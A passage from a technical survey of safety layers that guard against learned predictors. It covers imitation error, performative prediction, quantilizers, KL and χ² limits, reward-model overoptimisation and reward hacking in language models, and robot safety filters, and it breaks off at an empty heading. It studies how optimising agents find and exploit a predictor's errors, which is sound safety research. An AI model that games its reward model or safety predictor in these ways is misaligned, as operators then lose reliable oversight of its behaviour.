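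The expert's policy must be among the candidates, and the learner must share what it learns across steps, because quadratic growth returns if it fits a separate policy for each step. Quadratic growth is also unavoidable in general if the expert acts randomly. Foster and colleagues varied the length of a simulated walking task and an Atari game, and found that the learner's relative performance did not worsen as the runs became longer.

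The outlook is much worse for some systems with continuous actions, such as steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a learner's error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even if the effects of disturbances die out quickly both when the system is left alone and when the expert controls it. An error that grew by 10% per step would be almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps.

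The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, that are indistinguishable in the recorded data. Each expert's policy would make the other's system unstable. Taking no action would keep both systems stable but would imitate either expert poorly. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates well enough on the recorded data makes at least one of the systems unstable, and small errors then grow. The result applies to any learning method that produces such a policy from recorded runs alone.

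More complex policies can avoid the problem in this construction. In simulations, a policy that committed to several actions at a time accumulated less error than one that chose a single action at each step. Simple imitation also works if the expert's runs cover a wide enough range of situations. But if the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from recorded runs can prevent errors from growing exponentially in the worst case. In the main simulation, taking no action produced larger errors than the learned policies at first but eventually did better than all of them, so a passive fallback may be a good choice when a system is known to be stable by itself.

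The walking task that Foster and colleagues used also has continuous actions, but it showed no exponential growth. Such growth is therefore possible but should not be expected for every robot.

### When deployment changes the data

A predictor can also change the outcomes it is meant to predict. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give two hospital examples. When a model forecasts that a patient is likely to be readmitted, staff may arrange extra care that prevents the readmission. Doctors may also withdraw life-saving treatment because a model forecasts death, which makes the forecast come true. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) developed a theory of such cases, called performative prediction.

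In this theory, deploying a model θ produces data from a distribution D(θ). Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, explain two goals that are easy to confuse:

- A model is **performatively stable** if no other model would predict better on the data that its own deployment produces.
- A model is **performatively optimal** if no other model would have a lower loss once each is judged on the data that it would itself produce.

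Developers often respond to changing data by retraining on the latest observations. Suppose the true rate of harm is 0.6 − 0.5θ, where θ is the forecast rate, because people take more care after a higher forecast. Starting from a forecast of 0, retraining gives 0.6, then 0.3, 0.45 and 0.375, approaching the stable value of 0.4. Each round multiplies the distance from that value by 0.5. Under the 2020 theorem, retraining converges whenever a similar factor, ρ, is below 1. ρ depends on how strongly the data respond to the model and on the shape of the loss function.

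A safety layer with a threshold can violate that condition. Suppose an action always causes harm unless the layer blocks it, and the layer blocks it when the forecast probability of harm is above 1/2. If the forecast is 0, the layer allows the action, harm occurs, and retraining raises the forecast to 1. The layer then blocks the action, no harm occurs, and retraining lowers the forecast to 0 again. Farina and Perdomo give an abstract version of this endless alternation as an example with no stable model.

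Stability is provably always achievable if the developer may randomise among models. If a learning algorithm's average regret approaches zero, a random choice among the models it produces becomes stable as their number grows. This result holds however the data respond to the predictions.

But stability does not limit harm. If the developer in the threshold example retrains on all past data, the forecasts run 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, approaching 1/2. A random choice among these models is nearly stable, yet harm occurs in every other round, although always blocking the action would have prevented it. Performative optimality is no better here, because the forecast with the lowest squared error is exactly 1/2, and at that forecast the safety layer allows the harmful action every time.

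Real data also change for reasons unrelated to the predictor. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model both causes at once:

data at step t = (1 − αₜ) · (response to the model) + αₜ · (outside conditions)

Outside conditions can make retraining more stable, because they weaken the response to the model. If each round of retraining would otherwise multiply the distance from the stable value by 1.5, a constant α of 1/2 reduces this factor to 0.75, and retraining converges when outside conditions are steady. If they change, the stable value moves and the model has to follow it, so the limit on the total excess loss grows with the distance it moves. As before, this loss measures prediction error relative to a stable model, not harm relative to OPT.

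*Aligning Learning and Endogenous Decision-Making* (Cristian, Harsha and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that keeps every model that fits past decisions and outcomes well, then chooses the action with the best worst-case result among those models. With enough data, the models it keeps include the best available one with high probability. The method resembles the Bayesian committee of theories and has a similar limitation, because its guarantee depends on the range of models considered and does not cover arbitrary predictions.

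Zhao and colleagues, who searched the literature up to September 3, 2026, conclude that performative prediction and related tools do not by themselves give a consistency–robustness guarantee when the data depend on the policy. No later theorem appears to provide one. The example with two unlabelled actions shows that no useful cap on avoidable loss can hold for every possible reaction to the agent's behaviour. A theorem would need to assume either that an action's effects last for a limited time or that the operator knows a fallback that avoids lasting harm.

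Of the methods described so far, PROP comes closest to handling this kind of error. It compares the layer with the best policy, allows actions to change later states, and requires a fallback that recovers from disturbances. But the agent's reactions must be part of the MDP, so if being overridden changes how the agent behaves, the state has to include that change and the fallback has to be able to undo its effects.

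## Bounds when the agent favours actions that the predictor misjudges

An agent can reach situations where the predictor is unreliable through compounding mistakes or by searching for good ratings. If a safety layer allows whatever the predictor rates highly, an agent that compares many actions will tend to choose ones the predictor overrates. This can happen even if the predictor is right about almost every action and nobody intends to exploit its errors. Most theorems on the problem limit how far the agent can depart from a reference policy, a way of acting whose risks are already known, such as that of experienced human operators.

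### How a search finds rare errors

Suppose 0.1% of ordinary actions are dangerous, and the predictor gives exactly these actions its best rating. An agent that takes ordinary actions at random causes harm once in 1,000 actions. If it instead draws N ordinary actions and takes the best-rated one, it causes harm whenever at least one of the N is dangerous. The probability of that is

1 − 0.999^N

which is 9.5% for 100 candidates, 63% for 1,000 and over 99.99% for 10,000. The predictor's error rate on ordinary actions is 0.1% in every case, so a test on logged data would give the same result however hard the agent searches. Researchers call this procedure best-of-N sampling. Training an agent on the predictor's ratings has a similar effect, because it makes highly rated actions more frequent.

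### Limiting how often the agent takes each action

Let π₀(a) be the probability that the reference policy takes action a, and π(a) the probability that the agent takes it. If π(a) ≤ C · π₀(a) for every action, and costs are never negative, then

agent's expected cost = Σ π(a) · cost(a) ≤ C · Σ π₀(a) · cost(a) = C · (reference policy's expected cost)

This argument does not involve the predictor, so the bound holds however wrong the ratings are. Best-of-N sampling satisfies the condition with C = N, because it can choose an action a only if a is among the N candidates, which has probability at most N · π₀(a). In the example above, the bound for 100 candidates is 10%, close to the true 9.5%. For 1,000 candidates the bound is 100%, so it is useless.

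Such a limit, like the cap β in the conformal method of Prinster and colleagues, rules out any action that the reference policy never takes, even a good one.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed an agent called a quantilizer that enforces this limit. It ranks actions by predicted value and samples from the reference policy restricted to the top fraction q, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains. With q = 10%, it could draw 1,000 ordinary actions, keep the 100 best-rated and pick one at random. In the example above, it would cause harm about 1% of the time, compared with 63% for an agent that takes the best-rated of the same 1,000.

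Every action in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as under the reference policy, so C = 1/q. A quantilizer that uses the top 10% has at most 10 times the reference policy's expected cost, and one that uses the top 1% has at most 100 times. No other method with the same limit achieves a higher average rating. No action's probability can exceed π₀(a)/q, so the average rating is highest when the top-rated actions get this maximum probability until the total reaches 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

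The reference cost in this bound must count losses without subtracting benefits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers ratings that omit both good and bad effects. For example, 90% of ordinary actions might have an unrecorded benefit of 5 and the other 10% an unrecorded loss of 55. The reference policy loses only 1 on average, but if the predictor ranks the harmful 10% highest, a quantilizer with q = 10% loses 55 every time. The cost bound still holds, because the reference policy's expected cost before benefits is 5.5. Carey proves that if unrecorded benefits can be arbitrarily large, only exact imitation of the reference policy has a guarantee based on that policy's average performance.

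### When the limit is too loose

The main objection to quantilizers is that the bound may be true but useless. If ordinary behaviour leads to disaster 1% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 1% has a bound of 100% on the probability of disaster. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers perform poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences.

Hard tasks cause a similar problem because they require a small q. If only one ordinary action in a million solves the task, q must be about one in a million for the agent to choose such an action reliably. To keep the agent's risk below 1%, the reference policy's risk must then be below one in 100 million. Establishing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 million independent records without harm. The method is therefore better suited to tasks where ordinary behaviour often includes a good enough action.

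Repeated use can also weaken the limit. Two commands may be harmless separately but destroy data when an agent runs both. If operators run each one 1% of the time, independently, they run both once in 10,000 sessions. A quantilizer with q = 10% could run each command 10% of the time, destroying data once in 100 sessions, which is 100 times as often. Over ten such choices, the factor for a particular sequence can reach 10 billion. The factor stays at 10 if the choices do not affect one another and the total harm is the sum of the harm from each choice.

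Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which maximising the rating leads to bad behaviour. In one, the rating rewards a one-legged robot for leaning forward, so a fully optimised robot leans until it falls over. The quantilizers learned from between 380 and 3,835 human demonstrations per task. On all three tasks, they earned a higher true reward than the agent trained to maximise the rating. But they clearly outperformed plain imitation only on the robot task, with q = 1%, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The quantilizers were neural networks that approximated the top demonstrations, so the theorem did not strictly apply to them.

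### Limits on the average departure

A cap on every action's frequency is strict. Two common alternatives measure how far the agent departs from the reference policy overall:

χ² divergence = Σ π(a)² / π₀(a) − 1

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a) / π₀(a))

The χ² and KL divergences are both zero when the policies are identical. If the agent takes no action more than C times as often as the reference policy does, the χ² divergence is at most C − 1 and the KL divergence is at most ln C.

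The three limits differ greatly in how well they control very rare events. In the table, each limit is set to let a reference risk of 0.1% rise to at most 10%. The table then shows how high the same limits let the risk rise when the reference risk is 100 times smaller.

| Limit | Highest risk if the reference risk is 0.1% | Highest risk if the reference risk is 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| No action more than 100 times as frequent | 10% | 0.1% |
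| χ² divergence of at most 9.81 | 10% | 1.0% |
| KL divergence of at most 0.367 | 10% | 4.9% |

With a KL limit, making the danger 100 times rarer under the reference policy only halves the highest possible risk.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used the χ² divergence to bound the loss from an imperfect reward function. Their theorem applies to MDPs and compares how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action. Let r be the correlation between predicted and true rewards when the reference policy is in control. With both gains measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations,

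true gain ≥ (predicted gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

The predicted reward equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an uncorrelated error, when all three are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. A change of policy can raise the average error by at most √χ², so the error contributes at most √(1 − r²)·√χ² to the predicted gain. Subtracting this amount from the predicted gain and dividing by r gives the bound.

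With r = 0.8, a predicted gain of 0.9 and a χ² divergence of 1, the true gain is at least 0.375. If the divergence is 4 instead, the bound is −0.375, so the agent may do worse than the reference policy, but by at most 0.375. The operator needs to know r, which requires some measurements of the true reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in an MDP, almost no limit placed only on the differences between the policies' actions can guarantee a bound on the true loss, because small differences in action can lead to very different states. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, an agent that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy let the patient's glucose move far outside the healthy range.

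They tested several penalties in five environments with flawed reward functions. In the traffic task, for example, rewarding a high average speed led autonomous cars to block a motorway's entrance ramps so that traffic already on the motorway could move freely. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better).

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
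|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every agent did worse than the reference policy. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on the states visited scored −10.24, better than the χ² penalty, so measuring states may matter more than the choice of divergence. For single chatbot answers, penalties on actions and on visits are equivalent. The results show each penalty at its best strength, which an operator who cannot observe the true reward would struggle to find. The researchers also used a neural network to estimate the divergences between visits, so the experiments do not directly test the theorem's bound.

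### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Developers commonly use a KL penalty when they train a language model with a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer. Whether the penalty works depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors.

If the true reward and the error are independent and both follow normal distributions, selection wastes effort but is not harmful. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the expected true gain is then a fixed share of the predicted gain:

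variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of error)

If the variances are equal, half of every predicted gain is real, and stronger optimisation continues to help.

If the errors are heavy-tailed, all of the gain can be illusory. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward whose KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

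For example, suppose the reference policy gives an answer with predicted reward above t with probability 1/t². Then one in a trillion of its answers has a predicted reward above a million. A policy that gives such an answer once in 10,000 times, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, raises the average predicted reward by about 200, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.0017. If the probability were e^(−t) instead, giving such an answer once in 10,000 times would require a KL divergence of about 100.

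The result is "catastrophic" in the sense that optimisation achieves nothing. As the KL divergence approaches zero, the agent behaves almost exactly like the reference policy, and if the true reward is light-tailed, its average is no better than before. The same mathematics applies to harm, so if the reference policy's losses are heavy-tailed, expected loss can rise greatly even when the KL divergence is tiny. In the example, the χ² divergence would be about 10,000 and the most overrepresented actions would be at least 100 million times as frequent as before, so a limit on either could rule out the change.

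Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the KL penalty makes the average true reward grow without limit if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. They found that the scores a reward model gave to 16,000 answers from a language model were approximately normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too but does not prove it, and the researchers expect independence to fail in practice. Their unfavourable result shows only that bad policies with a low KL divergence exist, and training may not find them.

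A predictor that outputs a probability of harm has bounded ratings, which rules out this failure for the rating but not for the harm itself. According to *Whether or Where?* (2026), another method, *Best-of-Tails*, estimates how heavy the tail of the ratings is and uses the estimate to choose between optimistic and pessimistic selection.

### Measuring over-optimisation

It is expensive to test these effects with human judges. Gao and colleagues instead treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the source of true rewards. They used its judgements to train predictors with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised answers against each predictor. The true reward first rose and then fell. For best-of-N sampling, it followed

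true gain = d · (α − β · d), where d = √KL and KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The constants α and β depend on the predictor. Under this formula, the gain falls to zero at twice the value of d where it peaks, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. The researchers chose the formula from data with up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. Independent normal errors also cannot fully explain the results, because the gain declines after its peak.

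In these experiments, a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. It did not improve the true reward achieved at a given KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Reinforcement learning also needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N sampling for the same amount of optimisation, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not be safe for another. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

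More recent work measures how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider possible answers whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the predictor, p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given request, and K the limit on KL divergence, then

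true gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Once K exceeds the logarithm, a looser limit cannot raise this ceiling on the operator's gain, but it still lets the agent exploit the predictor's errors more. More data raises the ceiling slowly, from 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons to 5.2 with 300,000 when p = 1. The theorem does not limit how much the operator can lose.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction on predictors of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As in the 2022 study, no human judges were used; a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the true rewards. The researchers varied M from 600 to 300,000 and let the agent choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new requests. For the smallest predictor, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest true gain, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, so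 the experiment gives strong evidence of diminishing returns but weaker evidence for the square root.

Another 2026 experiment shows why a predictor's own scores are a poor guide to its reliability. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models by using each to select the best of up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 requests. The standard reward model scored its selections higher than the other two scored theirs, but a separate model standing in for human judgement rated the standard model's selections lowest.

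Staying close to the reference policy helps only if the predictor's errors concern behaviour that is rare under that policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this in a small model that allows exact calculation. When the predictor overrated rare bad outputs, optimisation raised the true reward from 0.31 to 0.67 and then lowered it to 0.40, but when it overrated a common bad output, the true reward fell from the start. In the second case, one tightly restricted way of adjusting the policy ended with a predicted reward of 0.87 and a true reward of 0.04.

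In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study the extreme case of an agent that knows its environment and fully optimises a fixed, imperfect measure of outcomes. They give conditions under which such an agent causes catastrophe while random or simple behaviour is safe. Under these conditions, a safe measure would need an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. Because the measure is fixed, their model does not cover an operator who corrects errors as they appear.

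### Pessimism with a mentor

Another approach is to make the ratings cautious. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that combining several reward models reduces over-optimisation but does not eliminate it. The paper applies pessimism to best-of-N sampling with a single reward model because training several is often too expensive.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove a guarantee for an idealised agent that can hand decisions to a mentor, a forerunner of the mentor-based agent of Ebtekar and Cohen. The mentor may be a person or a trusted policy. At each step:

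1. The agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined weight exceeds β.
2. It rates each plan by the lowest expected reward under any model it has kept, and finds the plan with the highest such rating.
3. It hands the decision to the mentor if that rating is zero. It also does so if models drawn at random from its beliefs suggest that the mentor would do better by more than a random margin.

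Now let E be an event that has never happened, such as the deletion of a company's backups. As in the method of Ebtekar and Cohen, the agent's models include a gloomy one that matches the true world until E happens and then gives the lowest reward, here zero, forever. Until then, the ratio of its weight to the true model's, c, stays the same. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the gloomy model and gives a rating of zero to any plan that would cause E immediately. It then chooses a different plan or defers to the mentor. Searching through more plans does not help it find an exception. With w as the true model's initial weight,

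P(the agent is never the first to cause E) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/(c · w)

For w = 1% and c = 0.1, a guarantee of 95% requires β = 99.995%. Nobody has to describe E in advance, but the agent's set of models must include both the true model and the pessimistic one.

The agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability of asking for help approaches zero. Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long this takes, and the calculations are intractable except for very simple sets of models.

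Pessimism of this kind does not keep the agent's behaviour close to the mentor's. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, and one action gives twice as much reward as the other. However high β is, the agent eventually takes the higher-reward action more than half the time. If that action also caused a harm that the rewards did not reflect, and the mentor had already caused it once, the guarantee would not stop the agent from causing it more often. An operator concerned about such harms would also need a limit on how often the agent takes each action.

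## Experiments with learned safety filters and prediction-following algorithms

Caching experiments directly measure how much performance an algorithm loses by guarding against a bad predictor when the predictor works well, which a worst-case theorem does not show. This is possible because researchers can calculate the fewest possible misses for any recorded sequence of requests. They have no such benchmark for robots, so they count accidents and unfinished tasks instead.

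### Caching with a trained predictor

Early tests of prediction-following caching used simple predictors and data from other problems. In *Robust Learning-Augmented Caching* (2021), Chłędowski, Polak and colleagues compared the main algorithms on real memory requests from 13 computer programs, with 16 slots per cache. Their predictor, Parrot, is a neural network that looks at the last 30 requests and the contents of the cache, and imitates the optimal choice of item to drop. They trained it on the first 80% of each program's requests and tested the algorithms on the last 10%. The fallback was the randomised method Marker.

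The simplest rule, which switches between Parrot and Marker based on their simulated miss totals, did best. The table gives misses divided by the optimal number of misses for two of the programs. In the last row, Parrot learned from only 1% of the data.

| Program, training data | Parrot alone | Marker alone | Switching by totals | Switching at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| astar, full | 1.08 | 1.52 | 1.09 | 1.14 |
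| bzip, full | 1.64 | 1.94 | 1.66 | 1.78 |
| bzip, 1% | 2.85 | 1.96 | 2.00 | 2.32 |

In the first two rows, protection increased misses by about 1%. In the last row, the switching rule had 30% fewer misses than Parrot and only 2% more than Marker. Theorems for rules of this kind allow up to 9 times the misses of the better component.

The proven guarantees were a poor indicator of which rule would perform best. Random switching has a much better proven factor than deterministic switching, but it took longer to settle on the better component. With fully trained predictors, the deterministic rules followed the predictor more than 97% of the time and the randomised ones about 90%. Trust&Doubt, whose proven ratio grows only with the logarithm of the error, scored 1.45 on astar, hardly better than Marker.

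Chłędowski and colleagues also tried DAgger, which trains a learner on the situations its own decisions lead to, but it did not help. On the largest set of requests, the best version of Parrot found 43.9% of requested items in the cache without DAgger and 43.5% with it.

### Guard on ordinary workloads

The wrapper Guard, by Chen and colleagues, intervenes only when it has evidence of a prediction error. It divides the run into phases and records which items are in the cache at the start of each. Suppose an item is dropped and then requested again in the same phase, while one of the original items is still in the cache and has not been requested during that phase. A perfect predictor would have dropped the unrequested item instead. Guard therefore drops a random original item that has not been requested, and protects the returning item until the next phase. In all other cases, the predictor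 chooses which unprotected item to drop. A perfect predictor never triggers the protection, so Guard keeps a consistency of 1.

Chen and colleagues used the same 13 programs with four predictors: Parrot, POPU, PLECO and LRB. POPU assumes that an item's past share of requests will continue, PLECO estimates the probability of each item's next request, and LRB uses decision trees to classify items as worth keeping or not. The table gives average ratios. Without a predictor, Marker averaged 1.394 and dropping the least recently used item averaged 1.478.

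| Predictor | Followed blindly | Switching with Marker | With Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLECO | 1.404 | 1.294 | 1.226 |
| POPU | 1.261 | 1.233 | 1.203 |
| LRB | 1.281 | 1.259 | 1.171 |
| Parrot | 1.363 | 1.315 | 1.338 |

In these tests, Guard reduced misses on average with all four predictors, because each was wrong often enough for Guard's corrections to help. The largest gain came on a sequence built from social network check-ins, where Guard lowered PLECO's ratio from 2.08 to 1.30. On a sequence built from bicycle-hire records, Guard with PLECO had a ratio of 1.90, slightly worse than five rival methods, which had ratios between 1.86 and 1.89.

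The ratios above are all below 3 and none came near a worst case, since Guard's proven limit for 16 slots is 8.6 and blindly following a predictor has no limit. The ratio can grow without limit only if requests keep triggering the same mistake, as in the earlier example with two slots and three items, and these workloads did not do that. The requests were also recorded in advance, so the cache's choices could not affect later ones. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about behaviour-dependent error.

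The ratios also exclude the overhead of running the predictor. Zhao and colleagues note that Guard's overhead figures exclude it too. However, Guard calls the predictor at most about four times for each miss under the optimal policy.

### Recognising danger and choosing a safe action

A robot's safety layer has to find an action that is safe in its current situation. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) tested whether predictors that recognise danger can also find such an action. The agents were vision-language-action policies, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into short sequences of movements. These policies are partly random, so a layer can request several sequences and choose among them.

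Bolla first used the simulator itself as the predictor. At each decision, the layer works as follows:

1. It saves the exact state of the simulation, runs the agent's proposed half-second sequence, and restores the state.
2. If the sequence breaks no safety rule, the robot executes the first half of it and then decides again.
3. Otherwise the layer simulates 15 other sequences from the same agent and picks the one with the fewest violations.
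4. If all 16 are unsafe, it also simulates two fallback movements, which lift the gripper by about 2 cm either straight up or away from the nearest object. It uses one of them if that would cause fewer violations.

Violations include pushing an unrelated object more than 5 mm, pressing with more than 200 newtons, and tilting a carried object too far. The table shows results for the agent π0.5 over 200 pairs of episodes on LIBERO-10, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks.

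| Outcome | Agent alone | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 88.0% | 83.0% |
| No violation | 70.5% | 94.0% |
| Both | 62.0% | 81.5% |

With the safety layer, the success rate fell by 5 percentage points, but the share of episodes that were both safe and successful rose by 19.5 points. The share in which the agent completed the task but broke a safety rule fell from 26% to 1.5%. If a success with a violation is worth nothing to the operator, the layer caused no net loss here.

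No real robot has such a predictor, because nobody can try a real action and then undo it exactly. Exact restoration failed even in two other simulated benchmarks. The layer was also too slow. It took 5 to 8 seconds whenever the proposed sequence was unsafe, while the robot moves for only a quarter of a second per decision. The results are best read as an upper limit on what better prediction could achieve with these candidates and this selection rule.

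Learned predictors did far worse at choosing among candidates. Bolla trained six networks to estimate the risk of a violation, using the simulator's results for all 16 candidates at each of 46,202 decisions. A network's score was the probability that it rated a random unsafe candidate as riskier than a random safe one, which is 0.5 for guessing. When candidates from all decisions were pooled, the five networks that received the proposed movements as input scored between 0.778 and 0.864, and a sixth, which received the situation but not the movements, also scored 0.864. When only candidates from the same decision were compared, the first five scored between 0.551 and 0.560.

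A network can be good at detecting danger without helping the layer choose a safe candidate. Suppose the gripper is next to a cup, and half of the 16 candidates would knock it over. A network that assigns a 50% risk to every candidate near the cup and 1% to every candidate in open space detects the danger well, but it gives the layer no basis for choosing among the candidates near the cup. When the proposed sequence was unsafe and a safe one was available, the best network picked a safe one 56% of the time, compared with 39% for a random choice. Training data may be part of the reason it didn't do better, since only 3.6% of the training decisions had both safe and unsafe candidates.

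Choosing a safe alternative also requires much more accurate information than detecting an unsafe proposal. In LIBERO-Spatial, a related set of tasks, Bolla added random errors to the object positions that the simulator used. With a median error of 2.35 mm, the layer still detected unsafe proposals well (0.95 on the same measure), but its rate of picking a safe alternative fell from 100% to 61% (chance was 28%).

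Median error poorly predicted how much of the safety gain was lost. A network that estimated positions from camera images had a median error of only 0.56 mm for objects unrelated to the task, yet it preserved 6.5 points less of the safety gain than random errors with about the same median. The network occasionally made much larger errors, particularly for objects the robot was handling. At a quarter of decisions, these errors made the simulated copy show a violation that had not happened, which stopped the layer from flagging a new violation of that kind.

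The fallback movements mattered more for safety than the choice among candidates. In 44% of the LIBERO-10 decisions where the proposed sequence was unsafe, none of the 64 candidates was safe. Without the fallback movements, the safety rate was 9.5 points below that of the full layer. With the fallback movements but no other candidates, it was only 3.5 points below, although success fell by 7 points instead of 5. Most of the benefit therefore came from comparing the agent's proposal with two simple fallback movements, but this comparison still used the exact simulator.

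### Counting unfamiliar situations as failures

Outside a simulator, a safety layer has to use a learned world model, a network that predicts the results of actions. The filters in the next two studies compress camera images into a list of numbers called the latent state, and their world models predict the next latent state. A value function trained on these predictions estimates how far the system is from failure.

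A world model may predict a harmless outcome for a hazard missing from its training data. In an example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a simulated car drives into a region that the training data doesn't cover, and the model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place.

Their filter, UNISafe, adds several networks that each predict the next latent state, and treats strong disagreement among them as a sign that the situation is unfamiliar. The value function counts any step where disagreement exceeds a threshold ε as a failure, so the filter learns to avoid unfamiliar situations as well as known hazards. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The fallback was a learned policy trained to maximize the margin from failure.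 The table gives results from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Share of time overriding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known hazards only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, simpler measure of disagreement | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate to one episode in five. The simpler measure, which does not separate lack of knowledge from ordinary randomness, had slightly fewer failures but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished.

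Seo and colleagues used conformal prediction on 100 held-out runs to choose ε. With 95% probability, at most 5% of the steps in a new run of the same kind will exceed ε. This limits false alarms in familiar conditions but does not limit missed dangers.

The fallback can also be unreliable in unfamiliar situations, so Seo and colleagues add a rule for stopping:

- If the estimated margin after the agent's action is above a set minimum, the action goes ahead.
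- If it is not, the fallback acts, provided that disagreement about the result of its action is at most ε.
- If disagreement about the fallback's action is above ε, the robot halts and asks for human help.

They demonstrated the rule on a real robot arm playing Jenga, a game of pulling blocks from a tower. When they changed the colour of the target block, disagreement stayed below the threshold and the robot continued. It halted when the images differed greatly from the training data. These are individual demonstrations, without a measured rate of correct halts. Halting, like refusing, helps only where stopping is safe.

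### Measuring the world model's error

Disagreement among UNISafe's networks is useful only if they disagree when they are wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) built a case in which the networks were wrong but disagreed little. A simulated car learned to avoid obstacles from 1,500 runs on a normal surface, then entered a slippery zone that made it travel 1.5 times as fast. The networks had all learned from the same runs and made the same mistake, so their disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car crashed.

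The car also crashed under Adaptive Conformal Filtering, which checks the value function only against itself. Both of its estimates were wrong in the same way, so its recorded error stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone.

Cao and Bansal instead compare the predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next camera image. The adaptive method of Gibbs and Candès turns these errors into a radius, and the filter uses the lowest margin found within that radius of the next predicted state. If the margin is 0.4 at the predicted state but falls to 0.1 within the radius, the filter overrides the agent, because 0.1 is below the minimum of 0.15 that Cao and Bansal used in simulation. In the slippery zone, the measured error rose sharply and the filter steered the car away in time.

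The accompanying theorem limits how often the error exceeds the radius. With Cao and Bansal's settings for their simulated robot arm, the limit is 47% of steps in a 100-step run and 32% in a 1,000-step run, and it holds with 95% probability. The theorem does not cover errors in the value function, and Cao and Bansal state that their method has no formal guarantee of safety. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. The filter's interventions can violate this assumption if the calibration runs contain no similar recovery movements. The resulting error is a form of behaviour-dependent error.

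In the simulated arm test, the robot had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under normal conditions, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others'. Cao and Bansal then disturbed the world model by delaying its images or changing its time step. Under these disturbances, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often stalled because it treated so many situations as unfamiliar that the fallback kept taking over. The new filter had the highest success rate and the second-fewest failures of the four filters.

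They also made 480 runs on a real robot arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the images arrived two-thirds of a second late, the best of the older filters rescued half as many failing runs as the new one. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, the new filter and UNISafe prevented most failures, while the other two filters prevented few.

The real-arm runs replayed recorded actions, so the agent did not respond when the safety layer overrode it. UNISafe had stalled in simulation, where the agent chose new actions after each intervention, but it did not stall in these runs. A test with replayed actions can therefore miss failures caused by the interaction between the agent and the layer.

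### Using the agent's confidence

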